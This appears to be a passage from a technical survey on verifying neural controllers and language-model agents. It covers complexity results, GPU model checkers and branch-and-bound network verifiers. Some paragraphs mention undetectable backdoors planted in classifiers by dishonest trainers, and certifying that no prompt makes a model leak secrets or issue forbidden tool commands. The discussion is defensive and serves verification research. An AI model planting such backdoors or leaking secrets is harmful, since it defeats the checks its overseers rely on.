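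The proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard turns any computation with limited memory into a concurrent program. It starts from a Turing machine, which has a tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Each cell becomes a process, whose state records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state. When the head moves from cell 5 to cell 6, the two processes share an action in which process 5 changes its symbol and releases the head, and process 6 receives it. The runs of the program match the runs of the machine, so EF accept holds exactly when the machine can accept. A fast checker for this one short formula would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

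Parallel hardware could still keep the depth low in principle. Repeated squaring on 2^k states has a depth of about k² for each temporal operator, which is polynomial in the size of the description. PSPACE is exactly the class of problems that a parallel machine with exponentially many processors can solve in polynomial time. For 100 bits of state, the depth is about 10,000, but a single squaring takes 2³⁰⁰ operations, or about 10⁹⁰.

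An ordinary search does much less work, roughly in proportion to the number of states. If it scales perfectly, a million times as many processors can explore a million times as many states in the same time. A million is about 2²⁰, so the extra processors allow 20 more bits of state, which is enough for five more toy robots but not for a single 32-bit number. Policies with memory use many such numbers. A recurrent neural network carries D numbers from each step to the next, and if each has b bits, the network is a finite automaton with 2^(bD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. With 64 numbers of 16 bits each, the automaton has 2¹⁰²⁴ states, though the policy may reach only a small fraction of them.

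Here too, choosing a policy is harder than checking one. On a listed graph, deciding whether a robot can reach the dock whatever the people around it do was P-complete. Kupferman and colleagues show that μ-calculus formulas expressing this kind of question make the problem EXPTIME-complete on concurrent programs. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time, but nobody has proved this for PSPACE-complete problems.

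### Neurons that are on or off

Even a single step of a neural policy can be hard to verify. Most of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs.

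Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example with two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) the output is 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, so the network seems to compute the larger of its two inputs, with a small error. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 100 and the specification allows an error of 1. The sum inside h₁ is never negative there, so that neuron counts as on throughout. The other two have four combinations:

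| h₂ | h₃ | Inputs | Output minus the larger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₂ at least x₁ | −0.69 to 0.07 |
| on | on | x₂ between 9% and 100% of x₁ | −0.69 to 0.07 |
| off | on | x₂ below 9% of x₁ | −0.52 to 7.90 |
| off | off | only (0, 0) | 0.07 |

In each row the error is a linear function on a polygon, so its maximum and minimum are at corners. The network violates the specification because it outputs 107.9 for the input (100, 0). None of the three test inputs falls in the row with the large error.

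A network with r ReLU neurons can have up to 2^r combinations of active and inactive neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfying given linear inequalities leads to an output satisfying others. A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short proof that one processor can check in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) agreed with the claim but found gaps in the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

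The 2017 proof that the problem is in NP works by guessing an input and running the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, and the proof didn't show that a suitable one has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on, which takes one bit per neuron. This leaves a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that one processor can solve in polynomial time.

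The hardness proof encodes a Boolean formula as a network. The formula joins clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and", and deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies it is NP-complete. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. For "not c", compute 1 − c.
2. For a clause with the terms u, v and w, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v − w). The result is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 otherwise.
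3. Add up the results. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when every clause is true.
4. Require ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½ for each input x, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

The fourth step of the 2017 proof was wrong because it allowed every number between 0 and 1. In the corrected version, an input of 0 turns on the first neuron and an input of 1 turns on the second, so choosing truth values means choosing which neurons are on. Some input then produces the required outputs exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

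A verifier usually has to prove that no allowed input reaches a bad output. This problem is the complement of deciding whether some allowed input does, and it is co-NP-complete. A list of the neurons that are on is a short proof of a violation, but if NP and co-NP differ, as theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

The combinations are independent, so any number of processors can divide them up. But a million times as many processors can cover only 20 more neurons in the same time. Each combination also requires solving a linear program, and linear programming is P-complete, so no known parallel algorithm does this very fast in every case.

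### Bounded and unbounded time

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) consider closed-loop systems, in which the policy acts repeatedly, where both the policy and the environment are piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is. They distinguish bounded LTL formulas, which concern only a fixed number of future steps, from unbounded ones. "The robot reaches the dock within 50 steps" is bounded, whereas F dock and G ¬collision are unbounded.

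Bounded formulas are decidable: some algorithm always gives the right answer. It copies the system's constraints once for each step and feeds the result of each copy into the next. The result is a finite set of linear inequalities with on/off choices, as for a single network. The number of choices grows with the number of steps, so a policy with 64 ReLU neurons has 3,200 over 50 steps. A million times as many processors would allow only 20 more choices, less than a third of those needed for one more step.

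Unbounded formulas are undecidable in general. A recurrent network that calculates with exact fractions can simulate any Turing machine, because it can store the whole tape in the digits of a number. Hosseini and colleagues put such a network in an environment that stores its last action, and use the formula F(a₁ > c), which requires one of the network's outputs to exceed a threshold c at some point. An algorithm that could check this formula for every recurrent policy could also decide whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so no such algorithm exists, however many processors are available.

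An earlier proof covered policies without memory, but Hosseini and colleagues point out a mistake in it. The proof built a step function out of ReLU neurons, but step functions are discontinuous and ReLU neurons can only produce continuous functions. The conclusion is still true, because the environment can supply the memory. If the environment stores each action and feeds it back to the policy at the next step, a network without memory does the same calculation as a recurrent one.

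Properties of many individual systems can still be proved, and Hosseini and colleagues verify some unbounded ones. For a safety property such as G ¬collision, checking longer and longer horizons will eventually find any collision that can happen, but it may never confirm that there is none. Real hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, so if the environment's state is also finite, the closed loop is a finite state graph and every LTL formula is decidable. But the graph has as many states as those bits allow, so the difficulty becomes state explosion instead of undecidability.

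### Transformers

Agents built on language models use transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. The most basic verification problem is whether some input sequence leads to a given output.

If sequences may have any length, it can be undecidable whether a transformer accepts any sequence at all. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove this for transformers with only two attention layers and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a transformer can test a polynomial equation in the numbers of tokens of each kind, for instance whether the number of a's times the number of b's equals the number of c's. Deciding whether it accepts some sequence then means deciding whether the equation has a whole-number solution. This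 is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve for all equations.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) showed that the problem becomes decidable with a limit on the input length or with fixed-width arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that with fixed-width arithmetic alone, it is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified form of attention in which each position copies from exactly one other. The problem therefore needs exponential memory in the worst case. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that P-complete problems resist parallelism.

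In the proof, the input is a record of a Turing machine's whole computation, in which an n-bit binary number labels each tape cell. Attention finds the most recent earlier cell with the same label, which is the same cell one step before, and the transformer checks that the machine updated it correctly. A transformer of size polynomial in n can therefore check a tape with 2^n cells. The shortest input it accepts can have more than 2^(2^n) tokens, which is about 18 quintillion for n = 6. A recurrent network cannot look back like this and would have to be exponentially larger to do the same job.

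Real models have a maximum input length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. It defines a leak as any output that an efficient test flags, which could also include a forbidden command to a tool. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, just as for ReLU networks. If the model picks tokens at random and the specification limits the probability of a leak, certification can also require counting, for every prompt, the random choices that lead to a leak.

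Feng and Stiller also found a type of transformer that is easy to certify. All of its layers except the last attend only to a short window of neighbouring tokens, and the last has a single attention head that attends to the whole input. The decision then depends on a ratio of two sums over positions. Multiplying out the denominator leaves one sum, so an algorithm can find the worst prompt by working from left to right and storing only the last few tokens. This takes polynomial time if the window grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Certification is co-NP-complete again with two layers that attend to the whole input, and large language models have dozens of layers.

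Trying every prompt parallelises perfectly, but the number of prompts grows even faster than the number of neuron combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a million times as many processors could cover prompts only one token longer in the same time.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness theorems all concern infinite families of problems. For one trained network and one property, the answer is fixed, and a program that prints it takes almost no time to run. Worst-case theorems therefore cannot predict how long a verifier will need for a particular controller. Subject to conjectures such as P ≠ NP, they rule out a verifier that is guaranteed to be fast on every controller.

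Many controllers are probably easier to verify than the worst case. Limits on the inputs often determine in advance whether a neuron is on, as happened with h₁ in Bollig's example. If they determine the state of all but u neurons, at most 2^u on/off combinations remain. Sälzer and Lange's method also takes polynomial time whenever the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Similarly, SAT solvers routinely handle industrial Boolean formulas with millions of variables, although they can fail on artificial ones with a few hundred.

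A small number of inputs helps too. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches at a flat boundary, and r flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

C(r,0) + C(r,1) + … + C(r,d)

regions, where C(r,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the r neurons. A controller with four inputs and one hidden layer of 256 neurons therefore has at most 178 million combinations that can actually occur, out of a nominal 10⁷⁷. A cluster of computers could check them all. A second hidden layer of the same size raises the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁶. If the policy sees a camera image, it has more inputs than neurons in this layer, and the limit is no help.

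Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that their proof for transformers needs networks that encode very large counters. Whether training ever produces such networks is an open question, and they describe the evidence as mixed. Sälzer and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler component of their own proof, comparisons such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's, and the transformers learned them well. This shows that training can produce some of the components, but not that it would combine them into a network that is hard to verify.

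Feng and Stiller construct a single transformer, with fixed weights, for which certification is co-NP-complete. This is more worrying for general-purpose agents than a hardness result that needs a different network for each instance. The start of the prompt contains a Boolean formula, the rest contains a proposed assignment, and the model leaks if the assignment satisfies the formula. Certifying the model for every assignment therefore means proving that the formula has no solution. Any agent that can reliably follow the instruction "do this if the assignment satisfies the formula" has the same problem, and an engineer can avoid it only by restricting what the agent may read or do.

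Cryptography provides something close to an average-case result. Feng and Stiller cite 2022 work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient algorithm can detect. Those assumptions are about typical instances, not rare worst cases, so a dishonest trainer can produce hard networks on demand. This matters a lot if the engineer does not trust the policy's supplier. The result is weak evidence about honestly trained networks, because honest trainers do not try to hide anything.

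Falling back on tests can miss failures. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models and ran every prompt in sets of 4,096. Among 30 cases with at least one leaking prompt, a random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak 41% of the time on average. Checking the full set removes that uncertainty and is easy to do in parallel, but only because the set is so small. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the requirements mean and leaving the agent useful. The theorems bear only on soundness, completeness and scalability. The field is also young, and much of its evidence is thin.

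There is good reason for optimism about verifying small controllers with a handful of sensor readings, but little for language-model agents that read arbitrary text. Parallel hardware helps most between these extremes. If one processor checks 10,000 neuron combinations per second, it can finish a network with 10 undecided neurons in about a tenth of a second, so parallel hardware is unnecessary. With 40 undecided neurons it would take three and a half years, which a thousand processors would cut to about 30 hours. With 200 there are about 10⁶⁰ combinations, and no machine could try them all. A verifier that can discard many combinations at once shifts the range where parallel hardware is useful towards larger networks, by an amount that depends on the network.

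## Measured speed on explicit state graphs

When a closed loop has few enough states to list, a checker can search its graph directly. For a safety property such as G ¬collision, it only has to check every reachable state for a collision. For an LTL formula such as GF dock, it has to search for a cycle that violates the formula, which is harder to spread over many processors.

### Two ways to look for a bad cycle

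Nested depth-first search is the standard method on one processor for finding the cycle described earlier, a reachable cycle through a marked node of the product graph. A first search goes through the product, and whenever it has finished with everything beyond a marked node, a second search starts at that node and looks for a path back to it. Each second search can skip any node that an earlier second search visited, so the total work grows only linearly with the size of the product.

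The simplest way to use more processors is to run this search on all of them, with each copy taking transitions in its own random order. This finds violations sooner because only one copy has to reach one. But if there is no violation, every copy has to search the whole graph, so the extra processors give no speedup. *Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search* (Laarman and van de Pol, 2011) discusses two algorithms that improve on this approach.

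CNDFS, one of the algorithms in the survey by Barnat and colleagues, avoids much of this waste by sharing results. When one copy has finished with a node, it colours the node in a shared table and the others skip it. Sharing disturbs the order that nested search relies on, so a copy must sometimes wait for another. In the worst case the copies still duplicate all of each other's work. A second algorithm, UFSCC, looks for strongly connected components and shares them while they are still incomplete. An earlier version shared only finished components, so it gained nothing on a graph that was one large component, such as the graph of a robot that can always return to its starting state.

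Breadth-first algorithms do not need a strict order. One of them, OWCTY (short for "One-Way-Catch-Them-Young"), deletes nodes that cannot lie on a bad cycle. It alternates between two steps until neither changes anything:

1. Delete every node that has no marked node leading to it.
2. Delete every node that has no predecessor left, and repeat for nodes that lose their last predecessor as a result.

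If any nodes remain, the graph contains a bad cycle. For GF dock, the toy robot's product has twelve nodes, since each of the six reachable robot states pairs with each of the two automaton states. The first step deletes the six unmarked nodes, because the automaton never leaves its marked state. The second step deletes the marked node for (0,2), because its only possible predecessors are at the dock, where the automaton cannot continue from its marked state. The other five remain because the node for (1,2) has a transition to itself and leads to the rest, so the property fails. If nobody could block the robot, the second step would delete all six marked nodes and the property would hold. The deletion would take five rounds, though, because most of the nodes lose their last predecessor only when the node before them is deleted.

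Another breadth-first algorithm, MAP, numbers the nodes and passes the highest marked number along the transitions until nothing changes. A marked node that receives its own number lies on a cycle. If there is no such node, MAP unmarks the nodes it has ruled out and starts again.

For a product with n nodes and m transitions, the algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Search | Worst-case work | Scalability grade | Can stop at the first violation |
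|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNDFS | depth-first | n + m | + | yes |
| UFSCC | depth-first | n + m | + | yes |
| OWCTY | breadth-first | n(n + m) | ++ | no |
| MAP | breadth-first | n²(n + m) | ++ | partly |

Barnat and colleagues call their scalability grades subjective and add that both kinds of algorithm scale well on multi-core machines in practice. In *The fast and the capacious*, the CPU tool LTSmin sped up almost linearly from one core to four. That test covered plain exploration, which is easier to parallelise than a search for cycles.

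OWCTY also avoids its worst case on many formulas. Its work is linear if every cycle in the automaton for the negation is either fully marked or fully unmarked, which is true for GF dock. However, the toy robot passes only under the assumption that nobody blocks it forever. With that assumption added to the formula, a violation is a run where the robot is free to move infinitely often but eventually stops visiting the dock. Barnat and colleagues give a formula of this form as an example that doesn't meet the cycle condition, so adding the assumption removes the guarantee of linear work.

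### Exploring a graph on a GPU

MAP was an early candidate for GPUs because each of its passes has the form of a matrix-vector product, with "take the maximum" in place of addition. Barnat, Brim and colleagues tried this on a card with 1 GB of memory in *CUDA accelerated LTL Model Checking* (2009). Over eight checks, the total time fell from 2,173 seconds on one CPU core to 415 seconds with the GPU, a factor of 5.2. On a leader-election protocol with 26 million states, the GPU ran for one second. The CPU spent 87 seconds generating the graph and converting it to a format the GPU could use, so an infinitely fast GPU would have saved one second out of 90.

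GPUexplore, which dates from 2014, removes this bottleneck by generating the graph on the GPU as well. Its models consist of processes that move one at a time, so a fleet of ten toy robots would be ten processes. The current version, GPUexplore 3.0, works in rounds:

1. Each block of threads copies a batch of unexplored states into fast memory on the chip.
2. Each thread takes one state and one process, and calculates where that process can go next. For the fleet, ten threads would share each joint state.
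3. The threads put the resulting states into a small on-chip table, which removes duplicates within the block.
4. The block looks up the remaining states in a large hash table in the card's main memory and adds any that are missing.
5. The rounds continue until no unexplored states are left.

Duplicates are very common because when two robots each move once, the fleet ends up in the same joint state whichever goes first. With ten robots, the search reaches a typical joint state ten times, once for each robot that could have made the last move. The fleet's 60 million reachable states would therefore need about 600 million lookups, at addresses scattered across memory. Two threads may try to store a state in the same slot at the same moment. To prevent a clash, the hardware provides an instruction that checks whether a slot is empty and, if so, fills it in a single step.

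Better software has helped make these tools much faster. Cassee, Neele and Wijs (2017), in *On the Scalability of the GPUexplore Explicit-State Model Checker*, report that the original version of GPUexplore took about 72 minutes on one model and a later version took 16 seconds. They attribute this 270-fold gain to improved algorithms, a newer GPU and a better compiler.

The speeds given earlier, 144 million states per second for GPUexplore 3.0 and 20 million for LTSmin, are peak rates. The GPUs were a Titan RTX with 24 GB of memory and up to four Tesla V100s with 16 GB each, and LTSmin ran on a 32-core Intel Xeon. GPUexplore's speed varied a lot between models. As the models grew, it rose in some families and fell in others.

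Using four GPUs made exploration at most 1.9 times faster than using one. The load was almost perfectly balanced, with each GPU exploring about a quarter of the states. *The fast and the capacious* attributes the shortfall to communication, because a GPU often has to store a new state in another GPU's memory. The four GPUs were up to 35.6 times as fast as the 32-core CPU, with the largest speedup on a model of a mutual-exclusion protocol.

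### Checking properties on the GPU

The CPU tools in these comparisons ran with property checking switched off, and the paper on GPUexplore 3.0 left temporal logic for future work. Safety properties are easy to add because a thread can test each new state for a collision when it generates it. GPUexplore 2.0 already did this. LTL properties are harder to add. Wijs notes in *The Hitchhiking Algorithm for Massively Parallel LTL Model Checking* that breadth-first search suits GPUs but is poor at detecting cycles during the search.

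The algorithm in *Hitching a Ride to a Lasso* (Osama and Wijs, 2024) builds on Piggyback, a 2012 algorithm in which each state that the search finds carries the name of a marked state that led to it. If the search gets back to the named state, it has found a bad cycle. Piggyback can miss cycles because a state can carry only limited information. Osama and Wijs proved that their algorithm is correct and always terminates, and they built it into GPUexplore. It was up to 150 times faster than LTSmin on 32 cores at proving that a system satisfies its formula. This best-case speedup is far larger than the sevenfold gap in peak exploration speed, so the choice of algorithm probably accounts for part of the difference.

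*Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) uses GPUexplore to check whether one finite automaton accepts every word another accepts. It recasts the problem as a search for an error state, which the tool can carry out by plain exploration.

LTL algorithms do not cover recoverability (AG EF dock). After exploring the graph, a checker could tag the dock states, then scan the whole table repeatedly, tagging any state that has a tagged successor. Each scan would parallelise well, but a long, thin graph would need many scans.

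### The memory limit

A fast GPU can fill its memory in seconds, so allowing an hour for the search does not let it store more states. At 8 bytes per state, 24 GB holds 3 billion states, and a search at 144 million states per second reaches that number in about 21 seconds.

Compression eases the memory limit to some extent. GPUexplore stores each state as a binary tree and lets states share the parts they have in common. A new state usually differs from an old one in only a few places, so it often adds just one 8-byte node. Using the node's address in the table to encode some of its bits shrinks it to 4 bytes. On the 24 GB card this left room for 4.3 billion states, and GPUexplore fully explored a model with 3.7 billion, though it had to use a slower method of resolving collisions in the table because the fastest configuration ran out of memory.

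An hour at the peak rate would produce 518 billion states, about 120 times as many as that table can hold. A chip ten times faster with the same memory would therefore not help with an hour-long job. Adding GPUs helps because each has its own memory. Seven of the test models were too large for one GPU, but four GPUs together explored all seven. Four times the memory still makes room for only two more yes-or-no variables, and an LTL check uses some of that memory, because the product of the state graph and a four-state automaton can be four times as large as the state graph alone.

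Symbolic model checking uses formulas or diagrams to represent whole sets of states instead of listing each one. *Property-driven Parallel Symbolic Model Checking of LTL* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) parallelizes this approach. The memory saved depends on how compactly the reachable states can be described, so a GPU's peak exploration rate does not indicate how fast symbolic model checking will run.

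### Swarms of small searches

A checker can also work without storing every state. *Swarm model checking on the GPU* (DeFrancisco, Cho and colleagues, 2020) introduced Grapple, a GPU tool that runs thousands of small, independent searches. Each search has a 48 KB table of nearly 400,000 bits in on-chip memory and uses one bit per state. If two states share a bit, the search treats the second as already visited and goes no further from it. Each search assigns states to bits differently, so one search may explore a state that another skips.

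DeFrancisco and colleagues tested Grapple on an artificial model with more than 4 billion states, using 100 randomly chosen states as targets. An old graphics card with 2 GB of memory reached all 100 in a little under an hour, after 34,500 searches. A comparable swarm on 24 CPU cores took three hours. A simulated FPGA (a reconfigurable chip) finished in 12.5 seconds, but its design worked only for this benchmark.

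The swarm also scaled well across GPUs. Four V100s reached all the targets in 42 minutes, and eight reached them in 21. The searches do not communicate, so they avoid the kind of traffic that limited GPUexplore.

Grapple is good at finding bugs but cannot prove that there are none. One test used the dining philosophers puzzle with 15 philosophers, who deadlock if each picks up one chopstick and waits for another. The model has 14.3 million states, and about 11% of the searches found the deadlock. If the searches are independent, 20 of them have a 91% chance of finding it, and the old card can run that many in about three seconds. But after 50,061 searches, which took nearly two hours, the swarm had still not visited 7% of the states. DeFrancisco and colleagues could measure this gap only because they already knew the total number of states.

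Coverage was worse on some much smaller graphs. For example, 6,765 searches covered only 76% of a mutual-exclusion model with 1.1 million states. DeFrancisco and colleagues suspect the cause is bottlenecks, states that a search must pass through to reach a large part of the graph. A search can fill its table before it gets through one. Closed loops may have the same problem, because a fixed policy removes most of the alternative routes. Grapple also checks only safety and reachability, so it cannot check GF dock.

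### Probabilities as matrix-vector products

Value iteration is the method of repeated sweeps mentioned earlier for finding the probability that a Markov chain reaches a goal. It starts from a guess of zero. If x holds one probability for each state that is not a goal, a sweep replaces x with

Ax + b,

where A contains the probabilities of moving between those states and b the probability of entering the goal in one step. Suppose again that a person blocks each of the toy robot's moves with probability 0.1 and that a blocked move costs one level of battery. The probabilities of getting back to the dock then develop like this:

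| Sweep | From (1,1) | From (2,1) | From (2,2) | From (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.819 |

After k sweeps, each number is exactly the probability of reaching the dock within k steps. A GPU can calculate all the rows of a sweep at once, but it has to run the sweeps one after another. Four sweeps are enough here because the battery soon runs out. If blocked moves used no charge and the person blocked 999 moves in 1,000, the value at (1,1) would take about 6,900 sweeps to come within 0.001 of the correct value.

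A variant called Gauss-Seidel uses each new value as soon as it is available. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) notes that it converges faster in practice. But a row may then have to wait for the rows before it, which makes a sweep harder to parallelise. The LTL algorithms involve the same trade-off between doing less work and being easy to parallelise.

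Early GPU tools accelerated only the numerical part of model checking. Cassee and colleagues cite an 18-fold speedup over a CPU for value iteration. *Towards End-to-End GPU Acceleration of PCTL Model Checking* (2025) presents the first checker to run every step on the GPU, from building the Markov chain to checking the formula. PCTL is a version of CTL with probability bounds in place of "on some run" and "on every run". A PCTL formula can require, for instance, that the robot reach the dock within 50 steps with probability at least 0.99. The tool supports only part of PCTL and keeps all its data in the GPU's memory, so the memory limit applies here too.

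Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a different approach with a tool called Tessa, described in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*. In their main example, several professors answer a scheduling poll. Each professor is away from email, filling in the poll or done. They can be interrupted before finishing. Twelve professors have 3¹², or 531,441, joint states. Because many professors can move at the same step, the matrix of transition probabilities has 5¹², or about 244 million, nonzero entries.

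Tessa stores the joint probabilities as a twelve-dimensional array instead of building this matrix, and it turns each step of the model into array operations, which suit a GPU well. The professors act independently, so a program can update the array for one professor at a time, with about 11 million multiplications per step. In the tests, Tessa's running time grew far more slowly with the number of steps than that of Storm, a leading CPU tool. Each extra professor still triples the number of states.

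The method covers only properties with a step limit. Li and colleagues say existing tools already work well on sparse models, where each state has few successors. The toy robot's closed loop is one such model. A robot with independent random noise in every sensor and motor would have a much denser model, so Tessa might suit it better.

### Protocols, puzzles and policies

The benchmarks in these tests are mostly communication protocols, mutual-exclusion algorithms, lift controllers and puzzles such as peg solitaire, and none contains a trained policy. Their speeds would apply to a learned controller only if someone could turn its closed loop into a finite graph whose states take as little computation to generate. A thread finds a successor in GPUexplore's models with a few comparisons and assignments, but in a learned closed loop it would also have to run the network, which takes about two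 million arithmetic operations for a policy with a million weights.

*The fast and the capacious* notes that GPUs do better when states have many successors, because more threads then have work early in the search. A single robot under a fixed policy would therefore keep few threads busy, but a fleet, or a robot among many people, could occupy a whole GPU.

The largest obstacle is that most learned controllers take real numbers as input. An engineer can round them, but six sensor readings with 37 possible values each already give 2.6 billion combinations, which nearly fill a 24 GB card at 8 bytes per state. A seventh reading raises the total to 95 billion. Rounding also changes what the proof covers, since each rounded state stands for a small region of real ones. For the proof to cover the real system, the graph needs a transition to every region the robot could enter from any point in the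 current one. Building the graph therefore requires finding every action the network could output within a region, and running the network at sample points cannot establish that.

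## Measured speed in verifying a single network

To verify a single decision of a policy, an engineer gives a verifier the network, a range for each input and a condition on the output, such as "the speed is never negative". The verifier looks for a proof or a counterexample. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, yet the best verifiers now solve most competition problems within a few minutes on one GPU.

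### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose that a robot sets its speed y according to the free distance x ahead of it, using a network of two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3)

The robot stands still if x is below 2 metres, speeds up between 2 and 3 metres, and drives at 1 metre per second beyond that. The task is to prove that it never reverses, meaning y ≥ 0 for every x from 1 to 5 metres.

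The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range of x through the network one operation at a time. The first neuron's input, x − 2, lies between −1 and 3, so its output lies between 0 and 3. The second neuron's input, x − 3, lies between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. The difference y lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These limits are correct but useless here. The lower limit combines the first neuron's smallest output, which occurs only when x is at most 2, with the second neuron's largest output, which occurs only when x = 5.

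A linear relaxation avoids this by keeping every limit as a function of x. If the input z of a neuron can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through zero, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A neuron that stays on or off over the whole range needs no relaxation.

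A lower limit on y needs the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, which enters with a minus sign:

y ≥ α(x − 2) − ½(x − 1).

With α = 1, the right side has a minimum of −1, at x = 1. With α = 0, its minimum is −2, at x = 5. With α = ½, x cancels out and the lower limit is −½ everywhere. The same method gives an upper limit of 1½. The true range is 0 to 1, so the relaxation removes most of the error but does not yet prove that y is never negative.

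A program has to choose thousands of slopes in a large network. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to choose slopes that tighten the limit. A poor choice makes the limit looser but never wrong, because every α from 0 to 1 is valid. Earlier verifiers solved a linear program, which finds the best limit for fixed values of l and u. In a deeper network, however, l and u depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Gradient descent can improve l and u too, and in an example plotted in the paper, it soon finds a tighter limit than the linear program.

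### Why the arithmetic suits a GPU

For a network with three weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, the relaxation produces a lower limit of the form

W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + b.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slope of the line chosen for each neuron, and b collects the constants. The verifier multiplies the matrices from the output back to the inputs, then finds the smallest value of the resulting linear function over the allowed range of x. To do this, it sets each input to the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative.

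The length of the chain of dependent steps depends mainly on the number of layers. A verifier can't draw the lines for a layer until it knows the ranges of that layer's neurons, so it bounds the layers in order and works back to the inputs each time. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case, advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Bounding one network takes 21 matrix products in a row. By a rough count, that is 2.8 million multiplications in a chain of about 200 steps, so about 14,000 operations could run at once on average. Widening the layers adds many more multiplications but barely lengthens the chain.

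Gradient descent lengthens the chain, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps for the first limit and at most ten for each later one.

### Branch and bound

If the limits are too loose to decide the question, the verifier splits it into cases. For the speed network, it can treat separately the inputs for which the second neuron is on and those for which it is off:

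- If the neuron is on, its output is exactly x − 3. With α = 1 for the other neuron, y ≥ (x − 2) − (x − 3) = 1.
- If it is off, its output is 0. With α = 0 for the other neuron, y ≥ 0.

Both limits are at least 0, so the robot never reverses. A verifier could also have split the range of x at 3, with the same result.

Larger networks need many splits. A GPU verifier keeps a list of undecided cases and repeats four steps:

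1. Take a batch of cases from the list.
2. Split each one in two, at a neuron or at a point in an input's range.
3. Bound all the new cases together, as one large matrix calculation.
4. Discard the cases that the new limits settle and put the others back on the list.

The search ends when the list is empty or when some case yields an input that breaks the condition. Parallel hardware helps because each case can be checked without the result of any other. One GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

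The gain is limited both early and late in the search. The search starts with one case, and each round of splitting can at most double the number of cases, so filling a batch of 400 takes at least nine rounds and filling one of 20,000 takes at least 15. A question that needs only a few splits therefore leaves most of the GPU idle. Later, the list of cases can grow faster than the GPU can shorten it, because every level of splits that settles no cases doubles the work.

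Memory limits both the batch size and the length of the list. On a GTX 1080 Ti, Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 or 400 cases and let the list grow to 12,000. Beyond that, their verifier switched to solving linear programs on the CPU.

They also needed linear programs to detect impossible cases, which bound propagation can't do because it discards the conditions that define each case. In their example, two neurons both receive an input x between −1 and 1, and the network outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Splitting both neurons gives four cases, two of which require x to be both negative and non-negative. Bound propagation gives those two a lower bound of −1, and no neuron is left to split. A verifier that relied on bound propagation alone would never finish the proof, so it would be incomplete. A linear program detects the contradiction, but it runs on the CPU.

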